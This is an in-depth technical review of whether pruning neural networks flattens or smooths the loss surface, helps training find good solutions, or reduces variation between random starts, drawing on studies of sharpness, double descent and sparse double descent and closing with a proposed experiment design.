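Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in sharpness. For example, suppose a network has a single ReLU neuron, which multiplies its input by a, replaces negative values with zero and multiplies the result by b. If the only training example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, the loss for positive a is ½(ab − 1)². The weights a = 1 and b = 1 fit the example perfectly, and so do a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both settings give the same output for every input. But the sharpness at each minimum is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second.

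Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that this kind of rescaling can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions. They also proved that the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, so measuring flatness by that volume does not help. Batch normalisation causes a similar problem, because doubling the weights that feed into a normalised layer leaves its output unchanged but divides the curvature along those weights by four. A pruned network could therefore appear flatter than a dense one just because its weights have a different scale.

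Ordinary training makes extreme cases like the two-weight example less likely. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (2021), Zhang, Reid and colleagues rescaled networks during training and found that flatness soon returned to a more typical value. Comparisons between networks trained in the same way are therefore more reliable than the example suggests. But even without rescaling, flatness did not always track test error, and the correlation was much weaker with some optimisers, including Adam. The probability that random initial weights would produce the same function as the trained network predicted test error more reliably than flatness did.

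Flatness can also mean that a network has learned little. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets* (Bain, 2021) plotted the loss around small image networks trained on CIFAR-10, adjusting the plots for the size of the weights. As iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) removed more weights, the surface around the winning tickets became flatter and shallower, while their accuracy stayed about the same. The surface was even flatter around randomly pruned networks, whose accuracy was 16 percentage points lower by the end of pruning. If a network's output hardly responds to changes in its weights, its loss surface will be flat whether or not its predictions are good.

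### Paths to a good sparse solution

Sharpness describes the loss surface around one point, but training also has to reach that point. In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) studied the paths available when training a sparse ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They gradually pruned a dense network during training, then used its final mask to train other networks that were sparse from the start, some from the dense network's original initial weights and others from new random ones. These networks ended with clearly lower accuracy than the pruned network, even though they had the same connections and could have represented its solution.

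Evci and colleagues used 500,000 training images to measure the training loss at many points on a straight line between the initial weights and the pruned solution. The loss fell along the whole line, whether it began at the original initial weights or at new random ones. The two curves were almost identical, so the original weights had no visible advantage in this test.

Training can miss such a line because each step follows the steepest slope, which may lead in another direction. On the line from the dense network's initial weights, the loss stayed nearly level for a long way before dropping sharply, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss fastest at the beginning. The line also can't be used to find the solution, because drawing it requires already knowing the solution.

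Evci and colleagues then looked for a low-loss path from the poor solutions that sparse training had reached to the good solution. A straight line crossed a barrier about as high as the loss of an untrained network, so they tried curves, each defined by its two ends and a third point that bends it. They adjusted the third point by gradient descent to minimise the average loss along the curve.

When the whole curve had to stay in the sparse space, the barrier became much lower but did not disappear. A more flexible curve with two adjustable points did no better. When the curve could use the removed weights, the same method consistently found a path where the loss was much lower and fell along almost the whole path. Restoring a deleted weight likewise turned a trap into a saddle point in the ring-shaped valley described in the theory of the loss surface.

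The poor solutions may still not be true local minima, since a more complicated sparse path out of them might exist. But simple curves usually connect solutions in dense networks, so any such path must be harder to find than in a dense network. The comparison is between sparse networks with the same mask and does not measure their sharpness. It is evidence against the idea that deleting weights makes the loss surface easier to search, because the path out of the poor solutions used the extra weights.

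### Sharpness and the length of training

Kuznedelev, Kurtic and colleagues (2023) made the most extensive comparison of sharpness in sparse and dense networks, in *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization*. They first studied how long a ResNet-50 should train on ImageNet, training a separate network for each combination of sparsity and training length. They trained the sparse networks with AC/DC, which alternates dense and sparse phases.

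| Sparsity | Number of epochs that gave the best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense | 88 |
| 80% and 90% | 250 |
| 95% and 98% | 500 or more |

The longest runs in this experiment lasted 500 epochs, and the networks at 95% and 98% sparsity were still improving. The dense network became less accurate when it trained for longer than 88 epochs.

When each network trained for its own best length, the network at 80% sparsity was slightly more accurate than the dense network, and the network at 90% was about as accurate. This comparison is fairer than giving only the sparse network extra time, but AC/DC trains all the weights in its dense phases, so it does not test training with fewer weights throughout. With a stronger training recipe, the dense network reached 78.78% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for the best network at 90% sparsity, which trained for five times the standard number of epochs. At 95%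 sparsity, the best result was 77.7%, after ten times the standard number.

Kuznedelev and colleagues also recorded the training loss and the entropy of the predictions, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes. By both measures, a network at 95% sparsity trained for 100 epochs resembled a dense network trained for only 24. At 80% sparsity, both figures were still slightly higher after 250 epochs than in a dense network after 100. A smaller network that labels photographs of faces also needed longer training when sparse. It did best with 25 epochs when dense and 150 at 95% and 99% sparsity, and the best networks at most sparsities ended with a similar training loss.

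Sharpness was measured with 20 steps of power iteration for AC/DC, RigL and gradual magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights in stages and never restores them. With all three methods, sharpness was lower at higher sparsity, and every sparse network was flatter than the dense one. Networks trained with AC/DC and RigL were slightly flatter than those pruned gradually. But sharpness rose with the length of training, and even the longest sparse runs ended before it levelled off.

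Part of the flatness therefore probably reflects unfinished training. With longer training, most of the sparse networks became more accurate as they became sharper, whereas their accuracy should have fallen if flatness were the reason they generalise. The sparsest networks were the flattest, but also the least accurate and the furthest from finishing training.

Unfinished training may not explain all of the difference in flatness. At 80% and 90% sparsity, networks trained with AC/DC stopped gaining accuracy within the range of training lengths tested, yet were still flatter than the dense network. The measurement could account for some of the remaining difference. Kuznedelev and colleagues calculated the Hessian over the surviving weights only, which can make a sparse network look flatter than it would over all its weights. The networks' weights may also have differed in scale, which can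 affect the measured flatness.

The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the rise in sharpness. The learning rate in these runs fell steadily from 0.5 to zero, so a run ten times as long took about ten times as many steps at very low rates. Lower learning rates allow sharpness to rise higher, at least in full-batch gradient descent, so longer runs may have ended with higher sharpness regardless of sparsity.

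### Barriers between successive checkpoints

Kuznedelev and colleagues also saved a network every 100 epochs during a 1,000-epoch AC/DC run at 95% sparsity, and measured the loss along the straight line between each saved network and the next. They found a barrier between every pair, and the barriers became higher as training went on. They concluded that sparse training has to overcome several barriers to reach an accurate network, and suggested that changing the mask helps it overcome them.

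Training may have gone around a barrier that lies on the straight line between two saved networks. There were also several dense phases between saved networks, so the removed weights were repeatedly available during training. When two networks have different masks, a mixture of them contains weights from both that were not trained to work together in either network. The measurement covered only a sparse run, so it does not show whether a dense run of the same length would have had lower barriers.

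They also tested how many of the removed weights need to be restored. In 100-epoch runs aimed at 95% sparsity, they kept some weights at zero even during the phases that are normally dense. Accuracy was 74.82% with all the weights restored, 75.09% with half of them at zero and 74.38% with 80% at zero. Extra weights were available during the search, as in Evci and colleagues' experiment, but these results suggest that most of the benefit doesn't require restoring all of them.

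### Sharpness in different pruned networks

Tartaglione, Bragagnolo and Grangetto (2020), in *Pruning artificial neural networks*, compared two equally sparse networks and found that the sharper one did slightly better. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on MNIST and gradually removed 99.57% of its weights. For comparison, they reset the surviving weights to their original values and retrained them with the same mask, which they called the one-shot approach. If flatness made pruned networks better, the flatter of two networks with the same sparsity should usually have the lower test error.

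The gradually pruned network had a lower training loss and a slightly lower test error than the other pruned network, but its five largest Hessian eigenvalues were larger. The comparison doesn't show whether either network was sharper than the dense one. Tartaglione and colleagues suggest that gradual pruning can reach a group of sharp but good minima that retraining seldom finds. They don't claim that sharp minima usually generalise better. The result resembles the effect of training ResNet-50 for longer, where the networks that fitted their data better were sharper.

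Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, found the opposite for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They ran ten rounds of IMP, each time deleting 20% of the remaining weights and rewinding the rest to their values at step 2,000. The final network was flatter and more accurate than a one-shot network, which lost the same share of its weights in a single step before rewinding and retraining. It was also flatter and more accurate than networks with new random weights or randomly chosen deletions. The ranking by sharpness therefore depends on the network and on what "one-shot" means, since Saleem and colleagues' one-shot network had its own mask.

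Their measurements also let us compare pruned networks with the dense one. They summed the logarithms of the 100 largest Hessian eigenvalues, and the table converts each sum into the geometric mean of those eigenvalues. The third column measures curvature along the surviving weights only. The fourth is for the same pruned network but also includes the weights deleted in the latest round, so it can be compared directly with the last column.

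| Round of pruning | Weights kept | Pruned network, surviving weights only | Pruned network, including weights just deleted | Network from the round before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 58.8 | 65.4 | 63.7 (dense) |
| 3 | 51% | 47.9 | 56.6 | 54.4 |
| 5 | 33% | 41.6 | 49.9 | 42.8 |
| 8 | 17% | 45.6 | 53.8 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 11% | 59.6 | 71.9 | 51.5 |

Measured over the surviving weights, the networks became flatter until about the fifth round, then sharper again, and by the tenth they were nearly as sharp as the dense network. But when the weights just deleted were included, every pruned ResNet-20 was sharper than the network it came from. In the first round, the typical eigenvalue fell from 63.7 to 58.8 over the surviving weights but rose to 65.4 with the deleted weights included. With the deleted weights included, VGG-16 also became sharper in two of the three rounds that Saleem and colleagues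 report, but slightly flatter in the first.

Saleem and colleagues explain this by proposing that some good solutions lie in valleys that are narrow only along weights whose best value is zero. Dense training tends to miss these valleys because they occupy little volume in the full space. Deleting those weights removes the steep directions and makes the valleys easier to find. This is the most direct support in these studies for the idea that deleting weights can help training find good solutions. It shows that training reaches a different solution after the weights are removed, but not that this solution is better than the dense one.

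At high sparsity, deletion alone made the networks sharper. The typical eigenvalue was 51.5 just before the tenth round of deletions and about 192 immediately afterwards, even when computed over only the remaining weights. Retraining brought it down to 59.6, so the flatness of a pruned network depends a great deal on how it retrains.

Saleem and colleagues also measured the training loss at 501 points on the line between each solution and the next, and found a barrier every time. Paul and colleagues had found no barrier between successive IMP solutions as long as pruning preserved accuracy, but they measured classification error instead of loss. The two results are compatible because loss can rise without any change in classification error. If a network's probability for the right class falls from 99% to 60%, its loss on that image rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but it still classifies the image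 correctly.

### When retrained copies separate

Heavy pruning can also make training more sensitive to the order of the data. In *A Three-regime Model of Network Pruning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and pruned it to between 5% and 80% of its weights. They retrained two copies of each pruned network with different random batches, compared the copies' outputs, and measured the training error on the line between their weights, much as in instability analysis.

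After full-length dense training, a barrier separated the copies when 10% or fewer of the weights remained, but there was almost none when 14% to 40% remained. Zhou and colleagues divide pruned networks into three regimes. In the first, a barrier separates the copies and their outputs differ considerably. In the second, there is no barrier but the outputs still differ. In the third, the copies are connected and their outputs are similar. Test error was usually highest in the first regime and lowest in the third.

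The best way to train the dense network before pruning also depended on the regime. If the pruned copies had a barrier between them, stopping dense training early or using smaller batches reduced the final test error. If they were connected, training the dense network to the end worked better. Similar patterns appeared with other image networks and in machine translation.

This study measures connectivity, a different property from sharpness, in networks at different sparsities. Its result goes against the idea that removing more weights makes the surface simpler, because the barrier appeared in the most heavily pruned networks. Like instability analysis, the study does not measure variation between random starts.

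Zhou and colleagues also trained the dense network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flat minima, before pruning it. This lowered the final test error when pruning was severe, with 5% to 10% of the weights remaining. A strong version of the method made the results slightly worse when 20% or more remained.

### Looking for flatness and sparsity together

Sharpness-aware minimisation minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. For the earlier example losses 10x² and ½x², the highest loss within 0.05 of the minimum is 0.025 and 0.00125 respectively, so the second minimum is better by this measure. In practice, each step moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

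*SAFE* combines these steps with a penalty that gradually pulls the weights towards sparsity. The method periodically finds the nearest setting of the weights with the required number of zeros, and the penalty draws the weights towards that setting during training. ADMM pruning, the main comparison, uses the same kind of penalty but does not optimise for flatness. On a simple network, SAFE ended with a lower top eigenvalue than ADMM. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was generally more accurate than ADMM and several other pruning methods.

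The difference was much larger when some training labels were wrong. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Sparsity | ADMM, 25% of labels altered | SAFE, 25% altered | ADMM, 50% altered | SAFE, 50% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.0 | 90.6 | 59.2 | 86.5 |
| 80% | 76.2 | 91.3 | 62.7 | 86.6 |
| 90% | 79.4 | 90.7 | 66.6 | 86.5 |
| 95% | 77.7 | 89.9 | 67.1 | 85.2 |

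When half the labels were altered, removing more weights improved ADMM's results by up to 8 points, which fits the earlier evidence that pruning limits memorisation. Seeking flatness improved results by 18 to 27 points at the same noise level. Sparsity cannot explain this gain, because both networks in each comparison were equally sparse. With SAFE, removing more weights brought almost no further benefit.

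These results show that optimising for flatness can produce flatter sparse networks and that such networks can generalise better, but not that pruning alone produces flatness. The sharpness measurement compares two sparse networks, so we cannot tell from it whether either was flatter than a dense one. Sharpness-aware training may also lower test error in ways that the top eigenvalue does not measure.

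### Whether pruning smooths the landscape

Other research links sparsity to a less smooth loss surface. According to *SAFE*, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied how batch size affects the training of sparse networks. Using these results and classical optimisation theory, they linked the difficulty of training very sparse networks to sharper landscapes.

In that theory, a loss is smooth if its slope changes slowly from place to place. Gradient descent must take smaller steps when the maximum curvature is higher, so raising it from 10 to 100 makes the steps a tenth as long and requires up to ten times as many. Slow training is consistent with a rougher surface, but badly scaled initial weights and unsuitable optimisers also slow sparse networks down.

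This does not necessarily contradict Kuznedelev and colleagues, who measured sharpness only at the end of training. A loss surface could be hard to cross and still be fairly flat where an unfinished run stops.

Researchers have not shown that pruning smooths the landscape. The strongest evidence for it is that sparse ResNet-50 networks had lower sharpness, but sharpness was still rising when training ended, and the measurement left out the deleted weights. In ResNet-20, including the just-deleted weights in the measurement reversed the apparent flattening. Paul and colleagues found that solutions from iterative magnitude pruning became sharper as sparsity rose. In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, unstable pruning led to flatter minima than stable pruning, but the networks they compared were the same size.

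The evidence about searching the loss surface is more consistent, and most of it favours having more weights during training. Sparse ResNet-50 networks took longer to reach a given training loss, and Evci and colleagues found an almost downhill path out of poor sparse solutions only when the removed weights could return. A better way to test whether pruning smooths the loss surface would be to train sparse and dense networks to the same loss, with the same final learning rate, and measure sharpness with and without the removed weights.

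## Sweeps over size and sparsity: test error and variation between random starts

Curvature measurements describe one trained network at a time. Researchers can also train many networks that differ only in size or sparsity, with several random starts for each, and record how test error changes and how much the results vary between starts.

### Double descent

As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak lies near the fitting threshold, the smallest size at which training can fit all the training data. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) trained fully connected networks of many sizes to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each. Test error peaked sharply at the threshold and then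 fell slowly. The curve they fitted to the larger networks gives an error of about 6.6% at 100,000 weights, 5.9% at a million and 5.4% in the limit of infinite size.

A small model shows where the peak comes from. Suppose a network computes random features of its input, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. There is one training example, and its label is too high by 0.1. With one feature, the network has just enough weights to fit the example. Fitting the faulty label makes the weight wrong by 2 if the random start gives the feature a value of 0.05 on the example, but by only 0.1 if the start gives it a value of 1.

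Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit. If the first network has two more features, with values of 1 and −0.8, the label's error shifts the weights by a total distance of only about 0.08. When there are many features, they are unlikely to all be close to zero, so an unlucky start does much less damage.

A network at the threshold can therefore need very large weights to fit its data, which makes its predictions on new inputs erratic. Penalising large weights limits this. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) found in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* that the peak at the threshold occurs even when all labels are correct, but that regularisation or averaging several networks can suppress it.

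### Bias and the sources of variance

To explain the peak, theorists split the average squared error on new inputs into bias and variance. Bias is the squared difference between the right answer and the average prediction of many trained networks. Variance measures how far individual networks' predictions are from that average. The predictions vary because the networks have different training inputs, label errors or random starts.

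These sources can also interact. Suppose the right answer for some input is 10, and networks from two random starts, each trained on two data sets, make the following predictions.

| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start A | 12 | 8 |
| Start B | 8 | 12 |

The variance is 4, and all of it comes from particular combinations of start and data set, since neither start and neither data set is worse on average. Averaging over either the two starts or the two data sets removes it.

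In *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) calculated each part of the test error exactly for a network with a random, fixed first layer, in the limit of many training examples, input dimensions and neurons. Bias fell steadily as the network grew. The peak in test error came from the interaction between the training inputs and the random start. Label errors made the peak higher but were not necessary for it.

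In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) studied the same kind of network and attributed the peak to label noise and the random start. The two accounts are compatible. D'Ascoli and colleagues measured the effect of the start while holding the data fixed, so they would attribute the whole variance of 4 in the table to the start.

D'Ascoli and colleagues found that, beyond the threshold and with almost no penalty on large weights, the bias and the variance due to the training inputs stay constant, so test error falls only because the other two variances shrink. Averaging K networks from different starts divides the variance due to the start by K, which has much the same effect as adding weights. In this model, adding weights makes runs from different starts agree more, contrary to the claim that removing weights does.

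### How variation depends on size

Geiger and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that train all their layers. Beyond the threshold, the outputs of networks trained from different random starts differed by an amount that shrank roughly as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of weights. The exponent follows from averaging over many randomly initialised neurons. With h neurons in each layer, the random part of the average shrinks as 1/√h. The number of weights grows as h², because every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so 1/√h is proportional to N^(−1/4).

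The extra test error that these differences cause is proportional to their square, so it should shrink as N^(−1/2). The fitted exponent was about −0.42, so the law is only approximate at the sizes tested. Averaging 20 networks made the test error nearly flat beyond the threshold, which removed the second descent. This is good evidence that large networks did better in this task mainly because their results depended less on the random start.

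On CIFAR-10, single convolutional networks with 40 to 64 channels per layer, a little above the threshold, reached about 67% to 72% accuracy. Averaging the outputs of 20 such networks raised accuracy to 80.5% to 80.7%. The best single wide network, with 1,280 channels, reached about 77.5%.

After averaging over several random starts, networks just above the threshold did slightly better than much larger ones. Geiger and colleagues note that this could support the old intuition that keeping models sparse is useful, but only for such averages. d'Ascoli and colleagues saw the same effect in a five-layer network when training changed its weights substantially, but not when the weights stayed close to their initial values. In both studies the smaller networks were dense but narrower, and a single small network still did worse than a single large one.

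### What the law predicts for pruning

If a network cut to a tenth of its weights behaved like a small dense network, the standard deviation of its outputs between random starts would grow by a factor of 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, for example from 0.10 to about 0.18. The variance would grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. With the measured exponent of −0.42, the extra test error would grow about 2.6-fold instead of 3.2-fold.

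This law may not hold for pruned networks, because it concerns width. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, explain that it holds both when the weights barely move during training and when the network learns new features, and in both cases the argument relies on averaging over neurons. A dense network with a tenth of the weights has only about 32% of the width. Pruning nine-tenths of the individual weights can leave every neuron in place, though each receives fewer inputs. If variation depends on the number of neurons, it might hardly change.

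Most pruned networks also inherit a mask, and often weights, from a dense network, so they might keep some of its consistency. But different runs produce different masks, which adds a source of variation that dense networks do not have. The masks can differ even when the initial weights are identical. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) changed only the order of the data between runs, and magnitude pruning still deleted different weights. We therefore cannot predict from the size law alone whether pruning raises or lowers variation.

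### Sparse double descent

He and colleagues varied sparsity instead of width. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after shuffling the labels of 20%, 40% or 80% of the training images. They then ran iterative magnitude pruning, deleting 20% of the remaining weights in each round. They used five random seeds on MNIST and three on the other data sets.

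As sparsity rose, test accuracy usually fell, then rose, then fell again. The four phases they describe are as follows.

| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Close to the dense network's | Close to the dense network's |
| Critical | Still high, but about to drop | Falls, then starts to recover |
| Sweet | Lower | Well above its low point |
| Collapsed | Drops sharply | Drops sharply |

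Lower training accuracy is desirable here because a network that scores 100% has memorised the wrong labels. Shuffling 20% of the labels among ten equally common classes leaves about a tenth of those images with the right label by chance, so roughly 18% of all labels are wrong. A network that learned the true classes and ignored every error would score about 82% on the training set.

The pattern mirrors ordinary double descent. Pruning takes a large network back towards the fitting threshold, where overfitting is worst, and then past it, where the network can no longer memorise every wrong label. The sweet phase generally lies above 90% sparsity, which takes at least eleven rounds of pruning to reach, so an experiment that stopped at 80% might find that pruning only does harm. The pattern is consistent with the benefit Jin and colleagues found with noisy labels, because they chose the best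 result from a range of sparsities.

More label noise moved the critical phase to lower sparsities and the sweet phase generally to higher ones. The three-part curve also appeared in VGG-16 and in ResNet-101 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. It did not depend on a particular pruning method, since deleting random weights could also produce it. It could also appear when the surviving weights were fine-tuned or retrained from new random values.

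Two results limit how far this pattern applies. He and colleagues did not see it in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with the original labels. They suggest that the peak there may be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, or that the disturbance from pruning may offset it. When they measured the best test accuracy during training instead of the final accuracy, it mostly rose with sparsity until the sweet phase and dipped only slightly in the critical phase. Much of the harm from moderate pruning therefore seems to come from training long enough to memorise the wrong labels.

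### Returning the weights, and the distance from the start

To test whether pruned networks generalise better because they sit in flat regions, He and colleagues restored the deleted weights at zero and continued training at a low learning rate. Their most informative case was a network in the sweet phase, trained on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels shuffled. If sparse training had found a broad flat basin in the full weight space, the network should have stayed near it. Instead it moved away and overfitted badly. The training loss fell all the way along the straight line from the sparse solution to the new one, and the new solution was sharper than the original dense network.

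So training stopped at the sparse solution only because the deleted weights were unavailable. Evci and colleagues also found that restoring deleted weights opened downhill paths, but those paths led to a better network, whereas this one led to memorised errors. With noisy labels, a network can benefit from being unable to reach the lowest training loss. The weights then have to stay deleted, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues, in their experiments on clean data, kept the benefit after restoring filters.

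He and colleagues propose that generalisation depends on how far training moves the weights from their initial values. They measure the straight-line distance between the dense network's initial weights and the final ones, counting deleted weights as zero, so a weight that starts at 0.3 and is later deleted counts as having moved by 0.3. Earlier research had linked longer distances to memorising wrong labels.

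On MNIST with 20% noise, the distance peaked at about the sparsity where test accuracy was lowest, then shrank as accuracy recovered. The match was weaker on CIFAR-100, where networks in the critical phase were less accurate than the dense network but had not moved further. He and colleagues suggest that weight rescaling, which can distort sharpness, may also distort this distance. The evidence is also only correlational, so an experiment that limited the distance directly at fixed sparsity would test the idea better.

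They also found an exception to the lottery ticket hypothesis. At some sparsities, networks with new random weights were much more accurate than winning tickets with the same mask. The networks with new weights went through the critical and sweet phases at lower sparsities, so at a given sparsity they could already have stopped memorising wrong labels while the ticket was still overfitting. Good starting weights make the training data easier to fit, which is a disadvantage when many of the labels are wrong.

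### Collapse at extreme sparsity

Some physicists treat the final drop in accuracy as a phase transition, like the sudden loss of a connected path through a material as its links disappear. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) pruned a fully connected and a convolutional network in 5,000 steps, fine-tuning after each one, on MNIST and KMNIST, a similar set of handwritten Japanese characters. They could remove up to 98% of the connections with minimal loss of performance. The fully connected network's accuracy collapsed when less than 1% of its connections were left on MNIST, and about 1.2% on KMNIST.

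They also rewired the surviving connections at random while keeping the number of connections at each neuron the same. These networks did worse than the original but could still learn, whereas equally sparse networks with completely random connections could not be trained. One likely reason is that random deletion cuts off many neurons. If a neuron has 100 inputs and a random mask keeps 1% of the weights, it has a 37% chance of losing every input.

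The sharp drop is convincing for these small networks, but the claim of universal behaviour is not yet convincing. That claim rests on two architectures and two easy data sets, and for the fully connected network on KMNIST, fluctuations prevented Pesce and colleagues from reliably estimating the exponents that describe the transition. The study gives a limit to how far pruning can go, but it does not compare the spread between random starts before and after pruning.

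### Measured variation between random starts

Testing whether pruning reduces variation requires comparing pruned and dense networks with about the same accuracy, each trained from many random starts. The closest figures are in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026). Johannsen trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and retrained its pruned versions from their original initial weights.

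| Weights kept | Average test accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.87 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 85.27 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 84.86 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 84.74 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 84.47 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 83.72 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 81.48 | 0.18 |

The network with half its weights varied more between runs than the dense one, at almost identical accuracy. But with five runs of each, one standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The largest increase over the dense network is 2.1-fold, so the table cannot show whether removing weights raises or lowers variation. Each seed also changed both the initial weights and the order of the data, so their effects cannot be separated.

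Two other problems make this study hard to rely on. Networks described identically, with 32 base channels and about 814,000 weights, scored 65.8% in the experiment on network size and 84.7% in the comparison of optimisers. In the experiment on size, Johannsen also placed the fitting threshold at a network that reached only 45.8% training accuracy, which is far from fitting its data.

Liu and colleagues also found more variation at high sparsity, but they did not compare networks of equal accuracy. These figures do not support the claim that pruning reduces variation, and they are too weak to show that pruning increases it.

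Accuracy is a poor measure of variation between random starts. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and networks from different starts always get 9,000 of them right but have an even chance on each of the other 1,000. Average accuracy is 95%, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 points, yet any two networks will have one right and the other wrong on about 500 images, or 5% of the test set. Networks that all made the same 500 mistakes would have the same average accuracy but would not differ on any image.

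Real networks behave somewhat like the first group. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes networks that averaged 94.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a few above 95%. The best-scoring seeds had hardly any real advantage. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), the correlation between a seed's results on two sets of test data was only 3.1%. The same paper cites Picard's result that 50 seeds of a dense ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ImageNet and a range of 0.5 points. A pruned network would have to be compared with a baseline whose accuracy already varies very little between seeds.

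Agreement between predictions would be more informative. Evci and colleagues measured it for pruned ResNet-50 networks but gave no matching figure for dense ones. Frankle and colleagues measured stability to data order, which is a separate question.

Changing the initial weights can also leave average accuracy unchanged even if individual networks make different mistakes. Earlier experiments had found that giving new random weights to networks pruned before training left their accuracy unchanged or even improved it. In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) observed that the distribution of the surviving weights hardly changed, which may explain the earlier results.

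### An experiment that would test the claim

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) offers a suitable design. It paired each of many random initialisations with several data orders, and each order with several initialisations. Initialisation and data order produced comparable amounts of variation. However, fine-tuning begins with pretrained weights, so the result may not carry over to networks that start entirely at random.

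A test of pruning could use the same grid for a dense network, a pruned network of full width, and a narrower dense network with as many weights as the pruned one. All three would need the same total training and, for the main comparison, about the same test accuracy. Comparing the pruned network with the narrower one would show whether any change comes from having fewer weights or from how pruning arranges them.

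About 25 random starts for each kind would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the 1.8-fold difference in standard deviation that the size law predicts. Repeating every start with five data orders would take 125 runs for each kind, which is feasible for a network as small as ResNet-20. The experimenter would average each start's predicted probabilities over the data orders, then measure how much these averages differ between starts, correcting for the variation that remains after averaging over only five orders.

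The pruned runs should be done both with a separate mask for each start, produced from that start, and with one mask shared by all starts. If pruned runs agreed more closely than dense ones only when they shared a mask, the extra agreement would come from information the mask retains from an earlier dense run. If they also agreed more closely with separate masks, that would be the first solid reason to think that pruning itself makes training less dependent on the random start.
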